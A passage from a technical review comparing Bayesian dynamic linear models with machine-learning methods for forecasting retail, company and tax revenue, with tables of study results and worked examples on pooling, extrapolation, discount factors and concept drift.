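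The comparison in the thesis favours the Bayesian models in some respects, and its result is hard to generalise. Van der Plas set the strength of the priors after preliminary experiments but describes the other methods as ready to use, which suggests that they had little tuning. The test covered only the last four months of data, which ended around April 2020, so the COVID-19 pandemic had probably begun to affect some of the stores. Van der Plas also kept the seasonal effects constant and refitted the models for each test period instead of updating them after each observation. The thesis therefore tests Bayesian regression with a flexible trend and does not show how much coefficients that change over time would help.

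Van der Plas describes two earlier comparisons that included a Bayesian regression, with different results. Tanizaki and colleagues (2019) found that the regression performed about as well as boosted trees and decision forests. Pavlyshenko found boosted trees the most accurate on weekly supermarket sales, though the Bayesian regression in that comparison had a simpler prior than the one in Van der Plas's thesis. Neither regression was a dynamic model in the sense of West and Harrison.

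The public Dominick's records would be enough for a direct test. They cover several years of weekly sales by item and store, and include prices and promotions. A forecaster could total the sales into category revenue, fit linked DLMs and a tuned LightGBM model using the same planned discounts for both, and compare their 12-week-ahead forecasts from the same series of start dates.

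## Accuracy on company and tax revenue, where histories are short

A retailer can train one model on thousands of sales series, but a company forecasting its total revenue gets only four new quarterly figures a year. Ten years of quarterly reports give 40 observations. A linear model with a level, a trend, a yearly season and two economic predictors has seven coefficients, which leaves fewer than six observations for each. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's rough guide for a regression on past values was 10 to 100 observations per coefficient. The test data also have to come from the same 40 quarters, so a difference in accuracy between two methods is often based on only a few forecasts.

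An investor who follows hundreds of companies can compensate for short histories by pooling them in a panel, a table with one row for each company in each period. A finance department or treasury usually has only its own revenue, perhaps divided by region or tax. Methods can rank differently in these two situations.

### Borrowing from other companies

Suppose a company's revenue has grown by 12% a year on average over its last four quarters, and that single quarters stray from its underlying growth rate with a standard deviation σ of 6 percentage points. Similar companies grow at 4% on average, and their underlying rates have a standard deviation τ of 3 points. If the quarters are independent, Bayes' rule gives the company's own $n$ quarters this weight:

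$$\text{weight on own record} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

With four quarters the weight is 9 / (9 + 9), or 0.5, so the estimated growth rate is 8%. With 24 quarters the weight is 0.86 and the estimate is 10.9%. Data from other companies affects the estimate most when a company's own record is short. This can also make the estimate wrong, since a company whose underlying rate is 12% gets an estimate 4 points too low in its first year.

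A random forest trained on a panel of companies borrows information across them less explicitly. If a company's recent figures resemble those of companies that later slowed down, the forest will forecast a slowdown.

### Forecasts at Microsoft

In 2017, Gajewar and Bansal forecast Microsoft's revenue by region using two methods. The first fitted three standard time-series models to each region separately and used whichever had been most accurate over the latest four quarters. The second was a random forest whose predictors included the forecasts from those three models, recent quarterly revenue, the horizon and the region. The time-series models needed 16 quarters of data before they could forecast, so a 24-quarter record yields only 26 training rows per region for the forest. A single forest trained on all the regions gave better worldwide forecasts than separate forests for each region.

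In the fiscal 2015 test, the forest's worldwide error one quarter ahead was 11% lower than the time-series method's. Its error was 38% lower in the largest region, which brought in about 44% of revenue, but 94% and 167% higher in two small regions.

The results for longer horizons show that a test this small supports few firm conclusions. The forest's worldwide error was 77% lower at four quarters ahead than at one, although forecasting further ahead should be harder. The test year allowed only one four-quarter forecast, and it happened to be close. Adding share prices raised the worldwide four-quarter error by 142%, and adding GDP raised it by 51%, but these figures also come from a single forecast.

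Microsoft's finance staff then used the model alongside their own judgement. In three successive quarters of fiscal 2016, the model's worldwide error was 53%, 10% and 90% lower than that of the company's experts. All of the model's and the experts' errors were below 5%, so a 90% reduction might mean an error of 0.2% instead of 2%. A model only as accurate as the experts would have a one in eight chance of beating them in all three quarters.

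### Machine learning against financial analysts

Financial analysts' revenue forecasts for large listed companies are a demanding benchmark. *Revenue forecasting for European capital market-oriented firms* (Kureljusic and Reisch, 2022) forecasts the annual revenue of 300 companies from 2010 to 2019 using the previous year's accounts and economic data. It compares the results with analysts' average forecasts from the first four months of each year. The table shows the mean and median absolute percentage errors for the analysts and some of the models.

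| Forecast | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| XGBoost | 17.2% | 7.7% |
| LightGBM | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| Neural network | 31.4% | 12.4% |
| Linear regression | 57.5% | 12.3% |
| Analysts | 59.5% | 5.2% |

The random forest had by far the lowest mean error, but the analysts had the lowest median error, so they were more accurate in a typical case. A few extreme cases can dominate the mean because annual revenue in the sample ranged from 2.5 million to 363 billion euros. If a company takes in 2.5 million euros against a forecast of 100 million, the error is 3,900%, which adds 6.5 percentage points to the mean over 600 cases.

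The results by industry suggest that this is what happened. The published figures for two industries, utilities and information, are inconsistent. In twelve others, which contain 512 of the 600 test cases, the case-weighted average error is 12.3% for the analysts and 13.5% for the random forest. The analysts' error in the remaining 88 cases would have to average more than 300% for their overall mean to reach 59.5%. Either a few misses were very large, or the 59.5% refers to a different set of cases.

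The split between training and test data also favoured the models. Kureljusic and Reisch drew the test cases at random, so a company's 2014 and 2016 revenue could be in the training data when the model forecast 2015. They argue that companies calculate each year's revenue independently of the year before. But the previous year's revenue accounted for 92.5% of the total importance of the forest's predictors, a measure of how much each one improves the fit. The forest could therefore estimate a missing year from the years on either side, while the analysts did not have the following year's revenue.

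A stronger test comes from Taiwan, where listed companies must publish each month's revenue by the 10th of the next month, so four years of history contain 48 revenue figures instead of 16 quarterly ones. *The Power of Machine Learning in Financial Forecasting*, a doctoral dissertation by Kuan (2025), covers 1,217 companies and 60 variables from their financial statements. Kuan trained six models on the preceding four years and tested them on 2019 to 2022. The table shows errors for annual revenue, with the root mean squared error given as a multiple of the analysts' error.

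| Forecast | MAPE | RMSE relative to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10.0% | 0.85 |
| Single decision tree | 15.0% | 4.52 |
| Analysts | 24.7% | 1.00 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 32.6% | 1.64 |
| Neural network | 47.9% | 1.18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 1.46 |
| Elastic net | 101.3% | 1.74 |

Nearest neighbours averages the outcomes of the most similar past cases, and the elastic net is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The random forest was the most accurate on both percentage error and squared error. The ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. The single tree was second on percentage error but last on squared error, which gives more weight to misses on large companies.

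The linear models' large percentage errors in both studies may be due more to differences in company size than to nonlinear relationships. A regression that minimises squared error in euros or dollars gives the most weight to the largest companies. An error of 100 million is a small percentage of an oil company's revenue but a very large percentage of a small firm's. Fitting growth rates or the logarithm of revenue would probably have narrowed the gap, because it puts all companies on a comparable scale.

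Kuan also forecast revenue one month ahead, and the random forest's median error was 8.0%. Kuan presents this as an improvement on Kureljusic and Reisch's 13.3%, but that figure is a mean. Their random forest for European companies had a median error of 6.7% on a harder one-year horizon, though its random split gave it an advantage.

Neither study tested the forecast that revenue will equal last year's. Kuan compared the returns on shares chosen using forecasts from the models, ARIMA and the language model GPT-4o. Those returns do not show which method had the smallest revenue error, because a model can pick good shares by ranking companies correctly even when its revenue figures are far off.

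### Transformers and company text

Researchers have since tried larger networks on company panels. For the thesis *Multimodal deep learning for multi-horizon corporate revenue forecasting*, Qiping Wu trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer on 155 companies from the S&P 500 index and tested it on later periods. Its MAPE was 9.3% one quarter ahead and 12.1% four quarters ahead. Information on each company's sector, growth and size improved the short-horizon forecasts, as expected for a model trained on many different firms. The thesis compares the transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, so it doesn't show whether either network beats a simple seasonal forecast.

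Qiping Wu also added information from earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, for five of the largest companies. The MAPE fell from 53.9% for the transformer alone to 48.7% with a measure of the call's tone, and to 43.0% with features that the language model Llama 3 extracted from the transcripts. All three errors are very large. A forecast that repeated the revenue from the same quarter a year earlier would have an error of 43% only if revenue had grown by about 75%. Five companies are too few to train such a network well.

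The CAME system of Wu and colleagues turns company text into "evidence cards", using only documents released by the forecast date. Each card holds an exact quotation, the part of the business it concerns, and the likely direction and strength of its effect on revenue. Fixed rules then check the quotation and its release date, which makes the input easier to verify. However, a language model may still have learned about later results during training.

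Some studies forecast only the direction of company revenue. *Forecasting Corporate Revenue by Using Deep-Learning Methodologies* (Gjorgjevikj, Vodenska and colleagues, 2019) used share prices and the tone of news articles to predict whether revenue would grow or decline at companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. A forecast of growth is equally correct whether revenue rises by 1% or 30%, so the results give little information about the size of revenue errors. The right benchmark would be always predicting growth, which is hard to beat for large companies in good years.

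### Dynamic models for scarce company data

Investors in young private companies have even shorter records. *Simulation-Informed Revenue Extrapolation with Confidence Estimate for Scaleup Companies* (Cao, Horn and colleagues, 2022) used 1,485 monthly figures from 129 software companies, or about 12 per company. Its second data set had 766 annual figures from 158 companies, or about 5 each. Most of the researchers worked at EQT, an investment firm that wanted forecasts several years ahead.

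Their model, SiRE, has the two equations of a DLM. Its state vector includes the level of revenue, its growth and the rate at which growth changes. The unusual part is how it uses other companies:

1. Find past records of companies in the same sector with the same type of customer, similar revenue and similar growth.
2. Draw at random one of the growth rates that came next.
3. Apply it to the company's latest revenue to produce a simulated figure for the next month.
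4. Update the state with that figure as if it were a noisy observation, then repeat for the following month.

If the company earns 2 million dollars a month and the drawn growth rate is 80% a year, the simulated figure is 2 × 1.8^(1/12), or 2.10 million. SiRE runs the whole procedure ten times and averages the results.

SiRE is closely related to a Bayesian dynamic model but is not fully Bayesian. Its updating step uses the same arithmetic as a DLM with known variances, but Cao and colleagues estimate the variances by maximum likelihood and then treat them as exact. A Bayesian analysis would put a prior on the variances and carry the uncertainty into the forecasts, which matters when a company has only 12 observations.

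The table gives MAPE from a rolling evaluation against five other methods.

| Method | Monthly data | Annual data |
|---|---|---|
| SiRE | 4.8% | 65.7% |
| Informer (a transformer) | 9.6% | 86.3% |
| DeepAR (a recurrent network) | 13.5% | 89.1% |
| LSTM | 18.9% | 95.0% |
| ARIMA | 20.9% | 96.0% |
| Prophet (trend and seasonal curves) | 39.0% | 107.6% |

SiRE did best on both data sets, followed by two neural networks that also learned from all the companies. ARIMA and Prophet, which used only one company's record at a time, did poorly. This is good evidence for pooling data across companies, and some evidence that a model with a simple fixed structure needs less data than a neural network. No method was accurate on the annual data, where forecasting zero revenue for every company would have given an error of 100%.

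SiRE's lead is less certain for two reasons. Cao and colleagues forecast 36 months or 12 years ahead, but the average company's record is too short to check forecasts that long, so most of the scores must come from shorter horizons. Their forecasting rule, as written, also allows the use of other companies' records up to the date being forecast. In a test on past data, this would include growth rates that were not yet known when the forecast was made, unless the team cut off the entire data set at each forecast date.

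SiRE's 95% intervals contained only 71% of the monthly outcomes and 55% of the annual ones. The intervals measure uncertainty about the average of the ten runs. Their formula divides by the square root of ten, which makes them about a third as wide as the spread of the runs would imply.

Fleder and Shah (2019) supplemented scarce quarterly reports with credit card transactions, which show spending at a company long before it publishes its results. A linear dynamical system suits this problem because it can treat revenue as a hidden state and card spending as a noisy measurement of it. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) describes their model as a classical linear systems model, so it has the structure of a DLM but is not fully a Bayesian dynamic model.

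Their average win rate was 57.2% over 306 out-of-sample forecasts for 34 companies, where a win means coming closer to actual revenue than the analysts' consensus. That is about 175 wins, compared with 153 expected by chance. If the forecasts were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but companies in the same quarter share economic conditions. The win rate also doesn't show how much more accurate the model was. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) points out that the test period, 2015 to 2019, included no market stress comparable to the COVID-19 pandemic.

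Fleder and Shah did not name their companies, so nobody can rerun the comparison on the same firms. Both 2025 papers instead combine the forecasts of several analysts. The Bayesian models in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* had hit rates of 82% to 84% over 552 forecasts. A hit usually means that a forecast was on the correct side of the consensus, which does not guarantee that it was closer to the actual figure. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* found only weak evidence that giving recent performance more weight improves the combination. This weighting works much like a discount factor, but it applies to the analysts' record rather than to revenue.

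### Tax revenue

Tax forecasters rarely have hundreds of similar series, but they can use many economic predictors. Wong and La (2024), who both worked at the treasury of the Australian state of Victoria, tested nine methods on two of the state's taxes in *Applying machine learning in tax revenue forecasting*: payroll tax, which employers pay on wages, and land transfer duty, which buyers pay on property. They trained the models once, using 23 property and economic indicators over 71 quarters, and tested them on the next 40 quarters, up to the end of 2019.

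The benchmarks were a random walk with drift, which predicts that growth will equal its past average, and AR(4), a regression on the previous four quarters. LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. The table gives RMSE relative to the random walk, so a figure below 1 means a smaller error than the random walk's.

| Method | Payroll tax, 1 quarter | Payroll tax, 4 quarters | Land duty, 1 quarter | Land duty, 4 quarters |
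|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(4) | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| LASSO | 0.89 | 1.34 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Elastic net | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 1.13 | 2.11 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost | 1.28 | 2.50 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

For payroll tax, the simple regression on past values was the most accurate method at every horizon. Wages change slowly, so the tax's own history contains most of the useful information, and the flexible methods did much worse four quarters ahead. Land duty follows the property market. LASSO and the elastic net forecast it with errors about 25% below the random walk's at two and three quarters ahead, but this advantage was significant only at the 10% level. The article's introduction names ridge regression as the best method for land duty, but in the detailed results ridge was worse than the random walk at every horizon.

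The two methods that did best on land duty are linear models, so the result is only weak evidence for machine learning over statistics. LASSO also has a Bayesian interpretation, because its coefficients are the most probable ones under a particular prior concentrated near zero. The gain probably came from restraining the coefficients, since 23 predictors are a lot for 71 quarters. When Wong and La added national economic indicators, raising the number of predictors to 166, most of the algorithms became slightly less accurate.

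XGBoost's lead over the random walk on land duty was larger at four quarters ahead than at one, and on payroll tax it was less accurate than the random walk at both horizons. These results do not support the 2021 view that learning algorithms do better mainly at short horizons.

Evidence from the United States is similar. *For Better or Worse?* (Chung, Williams and Do, 2022) compared machine learning with traditional statistical methods for forecasting local government revenue and found the traditional methods more accurate overall, although nearest neighbours forecast property tax better. Wong and La cite the property tax result to support their own finding on land transfer duty, but a property tax usually recurs every year, whereas a transfer duty depends on sales.

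How forecasters prepare the data may matter more than which method they choose. Miami University's *The Crucial Role of Preprocessing in Revenue Forecasting* summarises a 2024 study by Larson and Overton that reached this conclusion, and adds that adjusting for inflation does not always improve accuracy. The study covers one state, so its results may not apply elsewhere.

Converting a tax series from levels to growth rates is a preparation step that can have a large effect on accuracy. A random forest can't forecast above the highest value in its training data. If it is trained on the level of a tax that grows by 5% a year, its forecasts fall further behind every year, and after ten years the tax is 63% above that highest value. A forest trained on growth rates can forecast 5% a year indefinitely. Wong and La fitted growth rates, so this weakness does not explain the forest's poor results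 on payroll tax.

Annual data give flexible methods even fewer observations to learn from. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Public Budget Revenue Model Based on SVR and Neural Network*, forecast the budget revenue of Shanxi province in China from 23 annual observations and 11 predictors, including tax revenue, which is itself a large part of the budget. They concluded that the neural network was better than support vector regression because its error was smaller from 1999 to 2021. But they had trained both models on those years, so the comparison shows only which model fitted the training data more closely.

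Recorded revenue jumped by 58% in 2006, to 58.3 billion yuan, then rose by only 2% the next year. For 2006, the network gave 58.4 billion and the support vector model 46.1 billion. The network's near-exact match in such an irregular year suggests that it memorised the figure, which does not help it forecast 2022.

Trying many models on a short history also risks choosing one that did well by luck. *Off to the Races* compares 73,884 model specifications for 188 quarterly revenue and spending series, or 393 per series. A model with no real advantage has a 1 in 256 chance of beating a benchmark in all of eight quarters. Among 393 independent models like this, one or two would be expected to do so by luck, so the winner needs to be tested on quarters that were not used to choose it.

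There is less research on Bayesian tax forecasts, and it is older. Duncan, Gorr and Szczypula applied Bayesian forecasting to related series of local government revenue in 1993. Wong and La also describe a 2015 study by Carriero, Mumtaz and Theophilopoulou, who used Bayesian vector autoregressions on American and European data. A vector autoregression forecasts several series from the past values of all of them. With five series and four lags, each equation has 21 coefficients, and the prior keeps them from fitting noise.

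Wong and La report that these models gave better point forecasts and predictive distributions than simple methods, partly because their coefficients could change over time. This is the closest evidence for Bayesian dynamic models on public revenue, although the comparison was with simple forecasts, not random forests or neural networks. Earlier, Favero and Marcellino (2005) had found simple methods hard to beat, and attributed the failure of larger models to short samples and changes in institutions.

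Wong and La repeated their test on Victorian land duty, using only the property indicators, for March 2020 to September 2022, when COVID-19 disrupted the property market. LASSO and the elastic net, the best methods up to 2019, were now among the worst, and the neural network had the lowest error. The period is too short for a significance test, but a treasury that had chosen its model on the ten calmer years would have used one of the least accurate methods during the pandemic.

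## Revenue patterns that change over time

Wong and La's results for land duty show that a ranking of models can reverse when conditions change. Yanchenko and colleagues say that learning algorithms generally handle change poorly and are typically not "dynamic", a word forecasters use for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "dynamic"

Suppose a shop takes in $100,000 in an ordinary week, and each promotion has added $20,000. A rival then starts matching every promotion, so each one adds only $10,000. The shop's records contain ten promotions from before the change and two from after.

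1. A model can use past revenue as an input, for example by adding 20 to the last ordinary week's revenue. If ordinary revenue falls to 90, the forecast for a promoted week falls to 110. The promotion effect stays at 20.
2. Someone can retrain the model. Fitted to all twelve promotions, the effect becomes 18.3. Fitted to the latest two, it becomes 10, but then it rests on two noisy weeks.
3. A model can carry a hidden state, as a recurrent network does. The network will reduce the promotion effect only if its training data taught it to do so in similar circumstances.
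4. The effect itself can drift. If a fifth of each error goes into the effect, two weak promotions lower it from 20 to 18 and then to 16.4, without any retraining.

Once trained, a standard random forest or SVR can adjust to changing revenue patterns only through past revenue used as an input. Any other adjustment requires retraining. A DLM has a hidden state that includes the predictors' effects, so those effects can change over time.

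Including past revenue as an input can by itself make forecasts much more accurate. When American retail sales began growing faster in 1999, Chu and Zhang's two models without this input had larger errors than the three that had it. A straight line fitted to ten years of sales can already be below actual sales when the forecast begins, whereas a model that uses past sales as an input starts from the latest figures.

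### Growth beyond the training data

Using past revenue as an input does not help much if the algorithm cannot extrapolate. For example, revenue that grows by 10% a quarter might be 100, 110, 121 and 133, then 146 in the quarter to be forecast. The four known quarters give three training rows, each pairing one quarter's revenue with the next quarter's. The table shows what three methods forecast from these rows.

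| Latest revenue | Actual next revenue | Linear regression | Random forest | SVR, radial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133.1 | 146.4 | 146.4 | 129.1 | 127.6 |
| 146.4 | 161.1 | 161.1 | 129.1 | 122.0 |
| 161.1 | 177.2 | 177.2 | 129.1 | 121.5 |

The forest's forecast cannot exceed 133, the highest outcome in its training data, and it is below 133 because about 30% of the random resamples leave out the row with that outcome.

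The SVR uses the Gaussian (radial) kernel with a width of 10 and no tolerance for errors. Its forecast is a constant, 121.5, plus an adjustment for similarity to past revenue. When revenue is 133, the similarity to the nearest training row is 0.48, which adds 6.1. When revenue is 161, the similarity is almost zero, so the forecast falls back to about 121.5 even though revenue has risen. An SVR with a linear kernel would not have this problem.

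As with tax series, training on growth rates fixes this problem for both methods, and each then forecasts 146. But a forest still cannot forecast growth outside the range in its training data. If revenue has never fallen by more than 3% in a quarter, the forest cannot forecast a fall of 20%.

A forest's inability to forecast values outside its training range sometimes helps. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, note that it also prevents absurd forecasts. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes an open-source forecasting app, reports a case where the usual fix, training on changes instead of levels, made forecasts worse. Twelve months ahead, the error for US unemployment was 2.00 for a random walk, 1.80 for a forest trained on levels and 1.92 for the same forest trained on changes. Unemployment tends to return to familiar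 levels after a jump, but a growing company's revenue may never return to its old range.

### Short and long memory

A DLM with a growth term extrapolates easily, but its forecaster has to decide how fast the estimates should adapt. The discount factor $\delta$ sets this speed, and the simplest DLM has a memory of roughly:

$$\text{memory} = \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

A discount factor of 0.8 gives a memory of 5 weeks, and 0.98 gives 50. The table uses the same weekly noise as the earlier worked example, with a standard deviation of $4,000. The third column shows how much the estimated level fluctuates when the true level is constant. The last column shows how long the estimate takes to reflect 90% of a sudden, permanent change.

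| Discount factor | Memory | Random error in the level | Time to close 90% of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 weeks | 1.3 thousand | 11 weeks |
| 0.90 | 10 weeks | 0.9 thousand | 22 weeks |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | 0.6 thousand | 45 weeks |
| 0.98 | 50 weeks | 0.4 thousand | 114 weeks |

The best choice depends on how fast the level really moves. If it takes a random step with variance $W$ each week and the noise has variance $v$, the best long-run discount factor satisfies:

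$$\frac{(1-\delta)^2}{\delta} = \frac{W}{v}$$

With a noise variance of 16, a level that typically moves by 1 thousand a week calls for a discount factor of 0.78, and one that moves by 0.1 thousand a week calls for 0.975. A single shop's revenue may hardly drift for two years and then drop by 20 thousand in the week a rival opens. A model whose discount factor was chosen from those two years will adapt to the drop far too slowly unless someone intervenes.

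A model learns about the effect of promotions only in weeks that have them, but the discount factor adds uncertainty every week. With a discount factor of 0.98, the variance of the effect grows by 69% over 26 weeks without a promotion and becomes about eight times as large over two years. The first promotion after a long gap can therefore change the estimate a lot. This is sensible if shoppers have changed, but risky if that week was unusual for some other reason.

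Memory also matters when a forecaster runs several models and gives more weight to those with better records. Suppose one model gives each week's revenue a probability 5% higher than a second model does. After 104 weeks, the odds in its favour are 160 to 1. If the second model then does better by the same margin for a year, the odds still favour the first by 13 to 1. West considers this a drawback of the standard Bayesian score because it conflicts with the expectation that the right model structure will change.

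### Retraining and weighting recent data

Retraining is the simplest way for a learning algorithm to follow a changing market. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured how much it helps in retail. He trained ten global models, including LightGBM, XGBoost and several neural networks, on daily sales from M5 and on weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 mostly online retailers. He then forecast a year of sales under retraining schedules that ranged from weekly to never. Between retrainings, the models still received the latest sales as inputs.

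Never retraining raised the error of most models by less than 5%, with the exception of CatBoost, another boosted-tree method. On the weekly data, retraining less often improved accuracy, but probabilistic forecasts on M5 got worse. Zanotti attributes the small differences to stable demand in both data sets. His results therefore show that a retailer in a stable market can save computing time by retraining less often, but they are weak evidence about a market that has just changed.

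When a revenue pattern has changed, a model retrained on all the data still learns from outdated observations, while one trained only on recent data has less to learn from. In *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches. They trained one LightGBM model on all the data and another on the last 200 observations, then averaged their forecasts with weights based on the latest errors. If the recent-data model missed by 1 and the all-data model by 3, the squared errors are 1 and 9, so the recent-data model gets a weight of 0.9 for the next forecast. A second version adjusts the weights in small steps. Both versions also give older observations less weight in training, much as a discount factor does.

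The tests of these methods used simulated series with three kinds of change: a sudden switch, a smooth transition, and a period of alternating between old and new behaviour until the new one takes over. Each kind had 2,000 series of 2,000 observations. The table gives the average RMSE over the last 350 observations.

| Method | Sudden | Smooth | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, all data | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
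| LightGBM, last 200 observations | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LightGBM, all data, older data weighted less | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Regression on three past values, all data | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Exponential smoothing, last 200 observations | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Two LightGBM models, weights from latest errors | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Two LightGBM models, weights moved in steps | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

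Plain LightGBM trained on all the data had the highest error in every column, even with retraining every 50 observations. The statistical methods, including the DLM's relative exponential smoothing, were far more accurate, and the best version of the two-model method was more accurate than all of them.

The simulation has a serious weakness. Liu and colleagues built each series by joining two series generated by the same equation from different starting values. As they describe it, the rule linking past to future is the same before and after the change, so the test covers shifts between two paths but not a promotion that stops working. The regression on three past values also has the same form as the equation that generated the data. In the series with a sudden switch, it should be nearly impossible to beat before and after the join, so it is hard to explain why the best two-model method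 had 32% lower error.

### Forests with changing coefficients

A forest can also produce coefficients that change over time. Goulet Coulombe proposed such a method in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* (2020), which gives the model as:

$$y_t = X_t\beta_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad \beta_t = \mathcal{F}(S_t)$$

The first equation is a small regression, for example on the last two months of growth. In the second, a forest $\mathcal{F}$ sets the coefficients $\beta_t$ from a large set of economic indicators $S_t$. Each tree tries cuts on the indicators, fits the regression separately on both sides, and keeps the cut with the smallest errors. The forest averages over the trees to get each month's coefficients. An ordinary random forest is the special case in which the regression contains only a constant. Because each leaf holds a regression, this forest can extrapolate, and in the growth example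 it could forecast 146.

The forest's coefficients change with conditions such as inflation, whereas a DLM's change in response to new revenue data. Suppose promotions added 20 thousand dollars when inflation was low and 10 thousand when it was high. If inflation rises again, the forest's estimate can drop to 10 thousand at once, while the DLM's drops only after new promotions bring in less revenue. But if the training data contain no period of high inflation, the forest can't learn how promotions perform under it.

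Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested four such forests on British data through 2020, using 112 monthly indicators and re-estimating every model each month. The table gives average squared errors for 2008 to 2020 relative to a regression on past values, so a figure below 1 means a more accurate forecast than that regression. Large errors in 2020 dominate these averages. The random walk forecasts no change.

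| Method | Hours worked, 1 month | Retail trade, 1 month | Retail trade, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.46 | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.47 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| Boosted trees | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| Random forest | 1.33 | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| Changing-coefficient forest, two past values | 0.79 | 1.70 | 2.09 |
| Changing-coefficient forest, six past values | 0.79 | 1.02 | 4.48 |

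Only the forests with changing coefficients beat the benchmark one month ahead for hours worked, which swung further in 2020 than ever before. For retail trade, the series closest to a retailer's revenue, these forests did worse than the benchmark one month ahead and much worse three months ahead. This is probably because British retail sales fell sharply in spring 2020 and recovered within months, so a model that projected the fall forward was wrong when sales rebounded.

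Kernel ridge regression, a relative of SVR with the same radial kernel, had the lowest error for retail trade at one month. Its formula has no constant term, so it forecasts zero growth for inputs far from its training data. Its errors are almost identical to the random walk's in all three columns, which suggests that it learned little about retail trade and mostly forecast zero growth.

The training data included only one recession, in 2008, when economic activity and housing costs fell together. In 2020, most of the models that used many indicators wrongly forecast another collapse in housing costs. A retailer whose records cover only one recession could similarly misjudge which categories will lose sales in the next one.

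### Networks and pretrained forecasters

A deep state-space model combines a neural network with the equations of a dynamic model. The state moves as it does in a DLM, but a network trained on many series sets quantities such as the noise variances. For example, if earlier store refits had changed sales, the network could allow the level to move faster in the weeks after a new refit. This still depends on the training data containing similar changes.

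The state-carrying network of Iyer and Dabbeeru also learns its state equation during training. In their tests, training on a longer sales history made the network more accurate on Favorita but less accurate on M5. Accuracy may have fallen on M5 because shoppers' behavior had changed since the older sales, but the tests do not establish this.

Pretrained forecasters adapt to a series by using its recent history as input, without changing their parameters. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes theoretical work in which this resembles Bayesian updating. Training on many series gives the network something like a prior, which the input history then updates. Under the assumptions of that work, a longer history can improve the forecasts. After a break, however, a longer history also includes more data from before the break.

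*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) reports that pretrained models often adapt slowly when a policy change alters the course of an infectious disease. Changing how a model encodes the position of each observation, so that the encoding shows when the policy changed, lowered the errors without retraining. Errors fell most for forecasts that were made just before the change and extended past it. The technique resembles an intervention in a DLM.

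Results on economic data are more favourable. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested three pretrained models, Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai, on growth in New Zealand's GDP and its main sectors, using quarterly data from 1999 to 2024. Both the pretrained and classical models lost accuracy during sudden shocks, but the pretrained models regained it faster.

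The study's growth measure, which compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, may explain some of that recovery. If output falls by 10% for one quarter and then returns to normal, this measure shows −10% at first and +11% a year later. A model that has the earlier fall in its input could predict the rebound from that fall alone. The networks' training data may also have included some of the test period.

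### Sales and tax revenue in 2020

Few revenue studies use the pandemic to compare forecasting methods fairly, although it is the obvious natural experiment. *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) tests the three tools on a distributor's sales in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Forecasts for the first 12 months of COVID-19 were slightly better than those for the 12 months before, which the paper attributes mostly to the longer sales history. It concludes that the approach adapts quickly to new situations. However, the amount of data and the market changed together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of adaptation from that of extra data.

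A break in revenue can be hard to interpret at the time. The Tax Foundation reports that US state tax collections fell by 5.5% in fiscal year 2020, mainly because of a very weak final quarter. Some of the missing money was only late, because states had postponed income tax deadlines into the next fiscal year. The Tax Foundation estimated the real decline to be in the low single digits and expected a far smaller loss than many had feared.

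Suppose a state normally collects 100 million dollars of a tax each quarter. A weaker economy lowers the true quarterly figure to 95 million, but a new deadline lets taxpayers delay 15 million of their spring payments, so the state receives 80 million in spring and 110 million in summer. With the shares from the earlier intervention example, a DLM would lower its level to 95 million without intervention, or to 85 million if the forecaster had raised the prior variance to speed up learning. The intervention increases the summer forecast error from 15 million to 25 million because the model treats more of the delay as a lasting drop in revenue. A forecaster who knows about the new deadline can instead add the delayed 15 million back to the spring figure before updating the model.

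Forecasters can add such knowledge to other kinds of model too. *Forecasting pandemic tax revenues in a small, open economy* (2021) forecasts value added tax and personal income tax for 2020 to 2022. It uses an ARIMA model for a baseline that ignores the pandemic. A regression then includes the pandemic's effects through "subjective adjustments", which are the forecaster's estimates of how much the pandemic and the policies to contain it would change the inputs. The paper could not check all its forecasts against outcomes because some of those years were still to come.

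Other researchers used more up-to-date predictors to track the crisis. Lahiri and Yang (2022), in *Boosting tax revenues with mixed-frequency data in the aftermath of COVID-19*, compared several learning methods for forecasting New York state's tax revenue. Boosting was best at correctly updating the fiscal-year forecast, using two factors that summarise leading indicators for New York and the country. They also examined whether to restrict boosting to the most recent variables to capture abrupt changes. *Real-time Forecasts of State and Local Government Budgets* (2022) covers 48 states and finds that regressions using frequent economic and financial data beat traditional budget forecasting models. In both studies, new economic data can change the forecast before the revenue figures arrive, even if the model's coefficients stay the same.

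### The claim about limited time-variation

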